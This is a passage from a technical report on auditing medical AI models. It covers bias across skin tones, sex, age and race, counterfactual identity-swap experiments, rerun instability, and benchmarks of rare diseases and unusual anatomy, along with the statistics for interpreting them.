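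Two studies from 2026 tested newer general-purpose models. *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 656 photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. Gemini was more accurate, and stating the patient's skin type in the prompt did not significantly improve accuracy. *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* (Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang, 2026) used 92 skin lesions for each of five skin-tone classes. Equal group sizes make the comparison fairer, but the groups are small. Even if every lesion were a melanoma, the study could reliably distinguish a 10% false-negative rate in one group only from a rate of about 26% or more in another.

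Bhagwat and colleagues used photographs from a collection called Diverse Dermatology Images, as did *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* and *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types*, a study of an older model. Agreement between these studies would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between studies of separate groups of patients. Biopsies provide a reliable diagnosis, but doctors take them only from lesions that worry them. If doctors overlook more cancers on dark skin, those cancers will be missing from the test.

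### Where gaps come from

Small numbers in the training data may explain some performance gaps, but not all of them. A model trained on data from few Black women may not have learned how disease appears in them. However, Bhosale and colleagues note that several models wrote worse reports for White patients in MIMIC, although White patients are the largest group.

A model trained on biased labels can learn the wrong answers. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) examines SkinCon, a set of skin photographs whose annotators recorded visible signs such as redness and scaling. Among patients with the same disease, the odds that annotators recorded redness on dark skin were 0.17 times the odds on light skin. They recorded raised bumps and scaling about equally often on both, so the difference in redness was probably not simply due to less thorough annotation of dark skin. A model trained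 on these labels could learn to overlook redness on dark skin, and an audit that used the same labels would count those omissions as correct.

Differences in prevalence can have a similar effect. A model may learn that lung disease is rarer in young people and give them lower scores. More young patients who are ill will then fall below a threshold set for everyone.

A model might also use a patient's apparent age, sex or race as a shortcut. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained many image classifiers and checked how easily they could recover these characteristics from each classifier's internal representation. Classifiers that encoded more of this information tended to have larger gaps in underdiagnosis between patient groups, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82 in the examples they report. These correlations don't prove that the information causes the gaps, but some training methods designed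 to remove it also narrowed them, which is stronger evidence. Removing the information is not always right, though, because sex affects the risk of some diseases, such as breast cancer.

### Disease mix and thresholds

A model can perform worse in one group than in another even if it performs equally well on similar patients from both. Suppose it misses 5% of large fluid collections around the lungs and 40% of small ones, in both men and women. If 80% of affected men but only 50% of affected women have large collections, the model misses 12% of affected men and 22.5% of affected women.

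Auditors can test this explanation by selecting images so that each group has the same mix of disease. Kale and Bajwa drew 72 images for each of the 84 combinations of two sexes, three age bands and seven findings, with each finding either present or absent. They also checked that the mix of X-ray beam directions, which can affect performance, was similar in every group.

The matched design compares patients with the same finding, but not necessarily the same severity. Differences in severity could affect the comparison, because in another dataset MedGemma detected 40% of the smallest third of lung collapses and 55% of the largest third. Matching on severity as well would improve the comparison, but each added factor leaves fewer patients in each combination of factors.

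Auditors also need to compare patients within the same hospital. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) reports that CheXagent, an X-ray model, missed between 8% and 44% of cases on MIMIC, depending on the finding. On PadChest, it missed every case for five of the six findings. If two hospitals with such different results also differ in the racial makeup of their patients, combining their data could produce a racial gap even if the model performs equally well for all racial groups within each hospital.

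Using the same threshold for every group could also explain differences in false-negative rates. An auditor can test this by comparing the area under the ROC curve in each group, which does not depend on a threshold. If the areas are similar but the false-negative rates differ, the model ranks patients about equally well in both groups, but the shared threshold suits one group better. CheXzero's results on MIMIC partly fit this pattern, because the groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms.

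A gap caused by the threshold still affects patients, because the clinic will use that threshold, but it may be easier to fix. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) found that taking subgroups into account when setting thresholds could reduce missed rare findings on chest X-rays, although false-negative rates remained high. Even when a gap disappears after matching for disease, a hospital can use it to identify which of its patients the model will miss most often.

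### Whether corrections survive a change of hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 classifiers on MIMIC, some with ordinary methods and others with methods meant to reduce bias, such as giving more weight to small groups or penalising the model for encoding patients' characteristics. They then tested the classifiers on data from five other sources.

On MIMIC itself, the corrections often worked. Ordinary classifiers for an enlarged heart had false-negative rates that differed by about 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Some corrected classifiers closed this gap while keeping a similar area under the ROC curve. Among classifiers for "no finding", however, those with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, as the conflict between the measures would suggest.

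The improvements in fairness did not reliably carry over to other datasets. In five of 16 combinations of a finding and a patient characteristic, classifiers that were fairer on MIMIC tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, fairness on MIMIC had a positive but weak correlation with fairness elsewhere. One classifier trained on CheXpert wrongly labeled ill women and ill men healthy at almost the same rate on that dataset. On MIMIC, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

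When the researchers had only the original hospital's data, choosing the classifier that encoded the least information about patients led to smaller gaps between patient groups elsewhere than choosing the one with the smallest gap at that hospital. Neither method did as well as using data from the new location to choose. The researchers also reset the threshold for each dataset, so a hospital that kept the developer's threshold might see larger changes. They tested single-task image classifiers, and corrections to generalist models might transfer better or worse.

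In *FairEnc*, Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026) report a more encouraging result for a glaucoma model that combines eye images with clinical notes. They trained it on versions of each note with the patient's characteristics removed or randomly changed, and used other methods to remove such information from the images. The model's fairness advantage persisted on a second dataset with a different type of eye image, but that dataset is private, so other researchers can't easily check that finding.

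### Who gains from a correction

Suppose a model misses 10% of ill men and 20% of ill women. One correction narrows the gap to two points by lowering the women's rate to 12% and leaving the men's unchanged. Another closes the gap by raising the men's rate to 20% and leaving the women's unchanged. An audit that measured only the gap would favour the second correction, even though it harms men and helps no women. Researchers call this levelling down. Auditors can detect it by checking worst-group performance, because the highest false-negative rate is 12% after the first correction and 20% after the second.

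Yang, Zhang and colleagues warn that enforcing equalized odds often leads to levelling down. In their tests on MIMIC, though, corrections also narrowed gaps when they judged performance by the area under the curve for the worst-off group. This suggests the corrections did more than make results worse for everyone else.

Bhosale and colleagues corrected a report-writing model by discouraging it from encoding age, sex and race. On MIMIC, the corrected model's gap in GREEN scores between age groups of the same sex and race was 12.9 points, compared with 17.3 for LLaVA-Rad. On PadChest, its overall score was 0.25 points higher than LLaVA-Rad's, and its age gap was only about one point smaller. Correcting for one characteristic at a time usually reduced the gap for that characteristic but worsened results for the others.

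Because retraining is not always possible, *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests adding eight example cases from a balanced mix of patients to the prompt. With Qwen2.5-VL on glaucoma images, accuracy rose from 64.9% to 66.4%, and the average gap across sex, race and ethnicity fell from 9.9 to 5.8 points. Randomly chosen examples reduced the gap to 6.1 points, so balancing the examples added little. Another table in the paper gives different figures for the balanced method.

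Gu, Liu and colleagues retrained the same model for glaucoma, giving more weight to small ethnic groups. They report that this reduced the largest accuracy gap from 3.80 to 1.17 percentage points. But the retrained model answered a yes-or-no question correctly only 53.15% of the time, little better than random guessing. Hispanic patients made up 4.3% of the whole dataset. If they made up the same share of the 2,000 test cases, there were about 86 of them, and one more correct answer would raise that group's accuracy by about 1.2 points.

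## Experiments that change only the patient's stated identity

Patient groups matched by disease and hospital may still differ in other ways that affect a model's performance. Researchers can avoid this problem with a counterfactual test, in which they take one case, change only the words that describe who the patient is, and compare the model's answers.

For example, researchers might give a model the case of a 38-year-old Black woman with sudden pain in her side and blood in her urine, and then the same case with the patient described as a White man. They compare how urgent the model rates each case and which tests and painkiller it recommends. Since the rest of the prompt is identical, a consistent difference must come from the description of the patient.

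The test doesn't show whether either answer is right, so a model that undertreated everyone equally would pass. It also covers only the cues that researchers choose to include, while real records may reveal a patient's background through a name, an address or a doctor's phrasing.

The choice of comparison also matters, because adding any phrase to a case might change the model's answer. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) compares each case with a version that has one extra phrase about the patient's circumstances. To check whether an irrelevant change affects the answer, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, include a version that changes only the patient's eye colour.

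### Emergency cases in 32 versions

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published one of the largest of these experiments in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, repeating each case with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, 2025). Half the cases were real and half were synthetic (Young and Matthews, *EQUITRIAGE*, 2026).

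The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as having a high income, and more often advised no further testing for those with a low income. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a review, reports that patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ were more likely than the reference group to be directed to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. It puts the rate of mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients at about six to seven times that of other groups. That ratio alone doesn't show how many patients would be affected, because a sevenfold difference could be 7% versus 1% or 70% versus 10%.

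The extra care did not necessarily benefit patients. According to the review, the differences remained after correction for multiple comparisons, and neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported them.

The models in this experiment date from early 2025 or earlier. Results from other models vary by task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models. One of them, Qwen, suggested more transfers for uninsured patients and estimated that women needed less pain medication.

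### Answers that change on a rerun

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different decisions. Bellibatlu and colleagues call the rate at which this happens the instability floor. They ran 16 invented cases ten times each on a model identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, changing nothing between runs, and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per case.

Decisions differed in 8.7% of pairwise comparisons between runs. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The researchers had given no criteria for advising caution, so the vague question may explain some of the disagreement. The overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models.

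Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 cases and finds that a decision changes in 60 of them when the patient's race changes, and in 40 when the prompt is simply run again. It would be wrong to report that race altered 6% of decisions, because most of those changes may be random. But subtracting one figure from the other and reporting an effect of 2% would also be wrong. For a yes-or-no decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, in each case,

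expected rate of change = average rerun rate for the two versions + (difference in the probability of "yes")².

Small effects are hard to see because the difference in probability is squared. If changing the patient's race lowers the probability of "yes" by 10 percentage points, the expected rate at which the answer changes is only one percentage point above the average rerun rate.

The auditor's figures could also result from a large effect on a small number of patients. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 cases are borderline, and the model recommends intensive care 75% of the time if the patient is White and 25% of the time if the patient is Black. Switching the stated race would change the recommendation in about 50 of these cases, and rerunning them with the same race would change it in about 30. If random changes in the other cases add 10 to each figure, the totals are 60 and 40, as before.

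The direction of the changes would show the bias. In about 50 of the 60 changed cases, only the White patient would get intensive care, and in about 10 only the Black patient would. If the changes were random, the split would be close to 30 and 30. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend McNemar's test, which checks whether the split is more uneven than chance would explain. They also advise auditors to rerun both versions of each case, report each decision separately, and use the same settings as the deployed system.

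One such setting is temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. At a temperature of zero, three of four models run on the researchers' own computer stopped contradicting themselves, but a model run on a company's server still contradicted itself in 2.3% of comparisons.

The study doesn't establish whether any of the models are biased. Its only test of patient identity was a four-case pilot. Rerunning identical descriptions changed 5 of 24 decisions, and changing the patient's stated identity changed between 0 and 6, depending on the identity. The six changes were for a Black woman on Medicaid, and might have looked like discrimination without the rerun for comparison. The pilot was also flawed, because the reference prompt had different wording for two of the six decisions in each case.

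Random variation in the responses is unlikely to explain the results of Omar and colleagues, who compared how often each group received a recommendation. Randomness wouldn't consistently favour one group across so many responses. The researchers also reran 100 cases five times and found no significant difference between the repetitions.

### How often answers change and whom the changes favour

Young and Matthews's triage study shows why both measures are needed. They built 9,346 pairs of cases from real emergency records at a Boston hospital, changing the patient's sex and adding an invented first name to match. Five models rated each case from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). In a separate "blind" test, the researchers removed the name, age and sex. The two versions of each case should then have been identical, so differences between a model's ratings of them give a rough idea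 of how often its answers vary at random.

| Model | Ratings changed, sex and name swapped | Ratings changed, blind test | Women rated less urgent for each man rated less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

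The last column shows results from the test that swapped sex and name. Nemotron changed its rating most often, but it did so even more often in the blind test, and its changes disadvantaged women and men almost equally often. Its 43.8% is therefore poor evidence of sex bias. DeepSeek's two rates are almost the same, but when its ratings differed, it rated the woman as less urgent more than twice as often as the man (about 8% of all pairs, compared with about 4%).

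The blind test is an imperfect substitute for a rerun because it removed age, which may affect how stable the ratings are. When Young and Matthews put age back for DeepSeek, the ratio in the last column was 1.25, although identical prompts should give a ratio close to 1. They tested actual reruns only for Gemini, using a different server, and found changes in 0.4% of cases.

Telling the models to ignore demographics also lowered Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10, but it barely affected DeepSeek's, which fell from 2.15 to 2.12. A hospital would have to test the instruction on its own model before relying on it.

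### A test that found little bias

Doctors in the United States undertreat pain in patients from racial and ethnic minorities, so a model trained on medical text might do the same. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in November, some with several settings. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are smaller than their developers' leading models. The prompts either stated the patient's race and sex or used a name that suggested them.

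None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Changing the patient's identity typically altered answers 0.5 percentage points more often than a rerun did. On 50 cases written by a clinician, the largest average difference in pain ratings was 0.17 on a 0-to-10 scale.

The evidence about opioids is weaker. In some comparisons, the researchers could not rule out a difference of about 16 percentage points in how often the model offered the drug. Many of the models offered an opioid to nearly every patient, so the cases may have been too clear-cut to reveal a bias. The choice of model made a much larger difference than the patient's identity did. Depending on the model, White male patients received the higher dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

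In a smaller set of cases, the study also found that Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. Most of the gap came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. If the researchers had used only that name, they might have mistaken a reaction to it for an effect of race.

### When the answers should differ

Patients with the same symptoms sometimes need different care. A 25-year-old woman with severe abdominal pain usually needs a pregnancy test, because a pregnancy outside the womb can kill her, while a man with the same pain does not. A counterfactual test that counted every difference as bias would penalise a model for correctly recommending a pregnancy test only for the woman.

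In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) presented an early method for finding harms to health equity. They introduced EquityMedQA, a collection of 4,619 questions designed to provoke biased answers. They tested Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical language model, and collected 17,099 ratings from physicians, health equity experts and members of the public.

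Some of the questions come in pairs that differ only in the patient's identity or another detail, such as location. For each pair, physicians and equity experts first judged whether the ideal answers should differ, then whether the model's answers did, and finally whether the pair showed bias. A model can fail by giving the same answer to both questions when the answers should differ, since moving a patient to another region, for example, may change the most likely diagnosis. Changing the patient's race, however, should not change how a doctor calculates kidney function.

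Physicians found bias in 12.7% of the human-written pairs and equity experts in 18.3%, a gap that could be due to chance. Equity experts were also more likely to think the ideal answers should differ. On a separate set of single questions, the gap was much larger, with physicians reporting bias in 7.8% of answers and equity experts in 22.0%. Members of the public reported more bias than either group.

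Using several kinds of rater did not prevent oversights. One answer repeated a false belief about differences in skin thickness between Black and White patients, but only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged it. Most raters also failed to flag answers that recommended older kidney formulas that adjust for race, although newer guidance favours formulas that do not. Raters who rely on outdated medicine to decide what is justified may approve a biased answer.

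Researchers can also decide in advance which differences are acceptable. Bellibatlu and colleagues accept more referrals and earlier follow-up for patients with limited English, but not fewer referrals or later follow-up. They accept no differences based on insurance when a model rates urgency or chooses pain relief. The researchers set these rules themselves, and clinicians have not approved them. In their triage study, Young and Matthews left 22 cases out of the paired comparison because they involved conditions such as pregnancy or prostate disease. This avoids the clearest problems, but the comparison still includes diseases that affect both sexes at different rates.

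Patients' outcomes can provide a less subjective standard. Young and Matthews describe a 2026 study in which Jarrett and colleagues used them to judge changes in emergency priority. Mentioning homelessness, psychiatric history or substance use led to harmful changes, but mentioning race, language or insurance did not. Psychiatric history and substance use can be medically relevant, so a change in priority alone would not have shown bias.

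For a clinical tool, doctors in the relevant specialty and patients from the affected groups could agree before the test which differences are acceptable, because it is easy to think of a medical reason for a difference after seeing the results.

### Changing the image as well

None of these experiments changed an image, so they can't show how a multimodal model would respond to a patient's visible identity. In the skin study by Bhagwat and colleagues, the prompt stated the patient's skin type but the photograph stayed the same, so the study tested the effect of the stated skin type rather than the skin tone in the picture.

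Changing only the text can also make it contradict the image. A chest X-ray contains clues to the patient's sex and race, which would conflict with a prompt that describes a woman's X-ray as a man's. Editing the image to match is difficult. Redness looks different on darker skin, for example, so darkening the skin in a photograph means adjusting the redness too. A mistake would alter the medical evidence as well as the patient's apparent identity. Doctors would need to check that each edited image still shows the same disease at the same severity.

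## Tests on rare diseases and unusual anatomy

An audit can compare men with women because any large hospital treats thousands of both. It is much harder to audit a model on people with a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are fused at the lower end, because only about one person in 500 has one. Rare diseases are usually defined as those affecting fewer than one person in 2,000, but there are more than 7,000 of them, and *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that together they affect 3.5% to 5.9% of the population. A clinic will therefore regularly see patients with rare diseases, but may seldom see two patients with the same one.

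### Why an average hides rare cases

As in the screening example at the start of the report, a model can score well by always giving the common answer. If two of 1,000 scans show a horseshoe kidney and the rest show two separate kidneys, a model that always answers "two separate kidneys" is 99.8% accurate. Recognising the horseshoe kidneys as well would add only 0.2 percentage points, which is easy to miss when comparing models. Even in RadM-Bench, the radiology benchmark described earlier, rare diseases made up only 9% of the hospital cases.

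Models also have few examples of each rare disease to learn from. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies of text-based diagnosis. One of the systems, MINT, ranked the correct disease first in 47.6% of cases when the disease had appeared in its training data and in 7.0% when it had not.

A third cause is that models learn to favor common answers, which usually makes them more accurate. Suppose a blurred scan is 100 times more likely to look as it does if the patient has a horseshoe kidney than if the patient has two separate kidneys. The odds of a horseshoe kidney were 1 to 499 before the scan, so they are 100 to 499 after it, a probability of about 17%, and "two separate kidneys" is still the better guess. Favoring the common answer becomes a fault when the image clearly shows the unusual anatomy and the model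 gives the usual answer anyway. A test for this fault needs clear images and easy questions.

### A test of unusual anatomy

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called AdversarialAnatomyBench. It has 100 images of atypical anatomy and 100 matching images of typical anatomy, covering 20 parts of the body and seven kinds of imaging, including X-ray, CT and ultrasound. The questions, such as how many fingers a hand has or which side of the body the tip of the heart is on, require little medical knowledge. A model that ignored the images and always gave the usual answer would do well on the typical images but score zero on the atypical ones, because the correct answer for an atypical image always differs from the usual one.

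The 25 models averaged 71% accuracy on typical images and 28% on atypical ones. Three medical students with little radiology experience answered the same questions, and their accuracy fell only from 91.2% to 83.0%. The general-purpose models all date from 2025.

| | Typical images | Atypical images | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
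| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| MedGemma 4B | 69.9% | 33.0% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.1% | 26.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 25.0% | 71.0% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 42.9% | 11.1% | 36.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost as accurate as the students on typical images, and no other model was more accurate on them. A hospital that tested only typical anatomy would have chosen it, although it got about three-quarters of the atypical images wrong.

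The bias rate is the share of atypical images for which a model gives the answer that would be correct for typical anatomy. GPT-5 was wrong on 56.1% of atypical images and gave the typical answer on 49.1%, so almost nine in ten of its errors were the typical answer. The models reported two separate kidneys in 96% of cases where the patient's kidneys were fused into one, and answered "five" in 74% of cases where the patient had extra fingers.

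The bias rate makes sense only alongside accuracy. Lingshu-7B had the lowest bias rate of any model because most of its errors were not the kind the bias rate counts, but it also had the lowest accuracy on atypical images. About 69% of the students' errors were the kind the bias rate counts, but the students made far fewer errors than the models.

The comparison probably makes students look slightly better than they would in routine work, where they might see hundreds of ordinary hands in a row. Half of the test images were atypical, and a person who has just seen a six-fingered hand will start counting more carefully. The models answered each question separately, so earlier images could not affect their answers.

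Some of the figures are also based on very few images. Four of the 34 questions account for 45 of the 100 atypical images, and the question about the tip of the heart has only four. GPT-5 scored zero on the atypical images for 16 questions, and its gap between typical and atypical images widens from 36 to 46 points if every question counts equally. All the images came from public sources, so some models may have trained on them, which would make the scores too high.

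### What failed to close the gap

Larger models did not do noticeably better on atypical images. Mayer and colleagues compared five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. Between the smallest, with 2 billion parameters, and the largest, with 235 billion, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.0% on typical images but only from 25.0% to 25.9% on atypical ones.

Allowing more time for reasoning made little difference either, since reasoning cannot recover a feature, such as a sixth finger, that the model missed in the image. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each ran at three levels of reasoning effort, and their accuracy on atypical images varied by no more than four points.

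A prompt that warned of rare cases and non-standard anatomy helped somewhat. Seven of eight models gained between 4 and 14 points on atypical images, and the eighth, GLM-4.5V, lost 6. The gap between typical and atypical images remained for all eight. When "Unsure" was an allowed answer, leading models chose it for only 2.5% of atypical images on average, slightly less often than for typical ones (3.1%).

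Mayer and colleagues also reversed the expectation by telling each model that the image probably showed atypical anatomy. The prompt supplied an atypical answer and asked the model to change it only if the image showed direct evidence for another answer. GPT-5's accuracy on atypical images rose from 44% to 95%, which means little because the prompt contained the correct answer. The result for typical images is more informative because the suggested answer was wrong, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80% to 42%. The hip-fracture models described earlier similarly followed a false hint about the injured side.

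In another experiment, models had to draw a box around every kidney, finger or other structure in question, and the number of boxes counted as the answer. This should force a model to use the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 83.7% of typical images and 9.9% of atypical ones, so its errors on atypical images do not come only from how it words its answers. The cause is still unclear. The image encoder may lose the unusual detail, or the language model may override it.

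Asking the models more generally whether an image showed anything atypical worked no better. Most models answered yes for most of the images, including the typical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 99 of the 100 atypical images but named the variant in only about a third of them.

### Caution that looks like skill

Counting fingers is not a clinical task, and the benchmark does not show that patients with unusual anatomy would get worse care. As a first step towards finding out, Mayer and colleagues wrote questions about clinical decisions for 70 of the images. In one, the model must decide from an early pregnancy scan whether the woman needs only the routine follow-up scan or a referral for genetic counselling, which depends on whether the fetus's nasal bone is missing.

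The results reversed, with GPT-5 making the right decision for 88.6% of the atypical images and only 22.9% of the typical ones. It tended to choose the more cautious option, which was right for atypical anatomy and wrong for typical anatomy, so the higher score on atypical images did not mean it had become better at recognizing the anatomy. Its average over the two halves was about 56%, while always choosing the cautious option would have scored 50%.

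This was a small exploratory test, and its results depend on how the researchers worded the options. It still shows why tests of rare cases need to include ordinary ones. With the atypical images alone, GPT-5 would have seemed to handle rare anatomy well, and the test would have missed that it also recommended unnecessary care for most of the ordinary patients.

### Rare diseases in pictures and text

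Diagnosing a rare disease usually takes more than one image. *MMRareBench* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns published case reports into 1,756 questions about 403 rare diseases, with 7,958 images. The questions cover four tasks: naming the disease, planning treatment, relating the findings in different kinds of image, and choosing the next test. To stop models from reading the answer in the text, the researchers removed titles and summaries from every report and masked the diagnosis where the model had to work it out.

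They tested 23 models. These are the best scores out of 100, with the best medical model shown separately:

| Task | Best model | Best medical model |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Gemini 3 Flash, 76.6 | Hulu-Med-14B, 52.0 |
| Treatment planning | GPT-5, 49.2 | MedGemma 27B, 15.4 |
| Comparing images | GPT-5, 70.8 | MedGemma 27B, 27.3 |
| Choosing the next test | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 85.9 | MedGemma 27B, 56.0 |

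The top score for treatment planning, GPT-5's 49.2, was lower than the top score for any other task, even though the model was given the diagnosis. The score is the average of six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the plan names specific drugs and covers safety, and the grader gave credit only for criteria that a plan met completely. GPT-5's plans therefore met about three of the six criteria on average, which does not mean that half of the plans were dangerous.

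The ranking may also favour the models used to write and grade the test, or others from the same families. GPT-5.1 wrote the questions and reference answers, and GPT-5 came first in treatment planning. Qwen3-VL-235B graded the answers and came second with 35.9, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 35.8.

Ning and colleagues suggest that medical training uses up a model's limited capacity and weakens its ability to compare images. Their scores only partly support this. The medical models were much smaller than the best general ones, and MedGemma 27B scored higher at comparing images (27.3) than the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-72B (18.9). A fairer test would compare each medical model with the general model it was built from. The benchmark also has no common diseases or scores from doctors, so it cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from rarity.

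Results are similar for skin disease. *Mind the Rarities* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DermCase, a benchmark of 6,354 difficult cases from dermatology journals. The questions leave out descriptions of the skin, so a model has to get that information from the photographs. The best of 22 openly available models, MedGemma 27B, named the right disease in 26.1% of cases.

Liu and colleagues contrast the small MedGemma's 13.0% on DermCase with its 71.8% on common skin conditions. Rarity explains only part of the difference, because the model chose among 79 conditions in the earlier test but had to name the disease unaided in DermCase. DermCase also includes common diseases. Its two most frequent diagnoses are basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma, and journals presumably published these cases because they looked unusual or were hard to recognise.

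Further training on 5,154 of the cases raised the larger MedGemma's accuracy on held-out cases by about half and more than doubled the smaller one's. The collection covers 2,101 conditions, with about three cases each, so many of the held-out diseases may also have appeared in the training cases. MINT's low score on unseen diseases gives reason to doubt that the improvement would extend to conditions the models were not trained on.

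### A system that outperformed specialists

These results seem to conflict with those of DeepRare, a system that diagnosed rare diseases more accurately than experienced physicians. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model, normally DeepSeek-V3, directs the system's more than 40 tools. The system converts the description of the patient into standard terms for symptoms and signs, searches the medical literature and a store of similar cases, and runs older diagnostic software. From this evidence it drafts a list of possible diseases, looks up each one, and checks whether it fits the patient. If none fits, it collects more evidence and starts again. The published version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in February 2026.

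The comparison with physicians used 163 cases from a hospital in Shanghai. DeepRare put the correct disease first in 64.4% of them. Five physicians with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases, who could search the web but not use AI, averaged 54.6%. DeepRare and the physicians received the same list of standard terms instead of the original notes, so the physicians could not draw on the patient's story, ask questions or examine the patient. The researchers excluded 37 of the original 200 cases because physicians thought the notes contained too little information, so the comparison leaves out patients who would still need a diagnosis in a clinic.

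Two differences between DeepRare's task and the image tests explain much of the contrast. DeepRare receives no images, so if a patient has six fingers, someone has already noticed and recorded the extra one. The models in AdversarialAnatomyBench failed at that step. DeepRare is also meant mainly for patients already suspected of having a rare disease. The expectation of something common, which misled the image models, does little harm when the answer must be rare.

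The tools a model can use also affect its accuracy. Used alone, GPT-4o put the correct disease first in an average of 26.1% of cases across five public datasets. Within DeepRare, it did so in 54.7%. Adding genetic data for 168 patients raised DeepRare's accuracy in that group from 39.9% to 69.1%.

Language models without tools can be less accurate than much older methods at diagnosing rare diseases. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) compared seven language models with Exomiser, a program that matches a patient's symptoms to known genetic diseases. Exomiser ranked the right disease first in 35.5% of 5,213 cases, while the best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview from 2024, did so in 23.6%. DeepRare uses Exomiser as one of its tools.

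DeepRare's accuracy also depended heavily on where the cases came from. It was 74% on MyGene2, a collection of cases submitted by scientists and patients, and 29% on rare-disease cases from the records of a Boston hospital. When specialists reviewed 200 failures, they found that DeepRare had reasoned coherently but weighted some findings wrongly in 41%, and had chosen a disease that closely resembles the right one in another 38.5%. The results are good evidence that such a system could help a specialist clinic think of diagnoses, but they provide little evidence about whether a multimodal model can read an unusual scan or whether a family doctor's software would flag a possible rare disease.

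### Adding patients with common diseases

The RareLens project addresses that last problem. Its 157,525 written cases include 114,689 patients without a rare disease, so researchers can count false alarms. Several language models assess each case, and a further step learns how to combine their outputs. For screening, the researchers trained a single smaller model to reproduce the combined result from what a doctor knows at the first visit: age, sex, medical history and physical examination findings.

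On 31,505 test cases, the screening model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.917, slightly above GPT-5's 0.905. At the chosen threshold, its sensitivity was 77.8%, its specificity 93.5% and its positive predictive value 81.8%.

The last figure would be lower in ordinary practice, because about 27% of the cases in the dataset are rare diseases. If 3.5% to 5.9% of patients have a rare disease, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the formula at the start of the report gives a positive predictive value between 30% and 43%. Some of those patients already have their diagnosis. If only 1% of patients had an undiagnosed rare disease, about 11% of the alerts would be correct.

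The researchers drew their cases from published reports, which they found by searching for rare diseases, and from the records of a single US medical centre. If most of the rare cases came from the reports and most of the others from hospital notes, a model could tell them apart partly by how they were written. The researchers put every case into a standard structure, which may have removed some of these clues.

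An external test gives some reassurance. Among 371 patients with rare diseases and 916 without, RareLens flagged 78.4% of the rare cases, about the same as before, while physicians working without it flagged 36.9%. Chen and colleagues again used past cases. RareLens also works from text, including written reports of scans, so the test doesn't show how well a model reads the images themselves.

### How many rare cases a test needs

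The limit of about 3 ÷ *n* used earlier for serious errors is known as the rule of three. If a model misses a condition with probability *p*, its chance of missing none of *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n* when *n* is large.

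A model that finds the condition in all 300 cases could therefore still miss about 1% of patients. The exact formula is better for very small samples. With four images, as in the question about the tip of the heart, a model with a perfect score could still have a miss rate of 53%.

Collecting 300 cases is a large task. These are the numbers of people a tester would have to examine, on average, to find 300 with each variant, using the frequencies that Mayer and colleagues give:

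| Variant | Frequency | People needed for 300 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Horseshoe kidney | 1 in 500 | 150,000 |
| Extra fingers or toes | 1 in 800 to 1 in 2,700 births | 240,000 to 810,000 |
| Organs in mirror image | 1 in 10,000 | 3 million |

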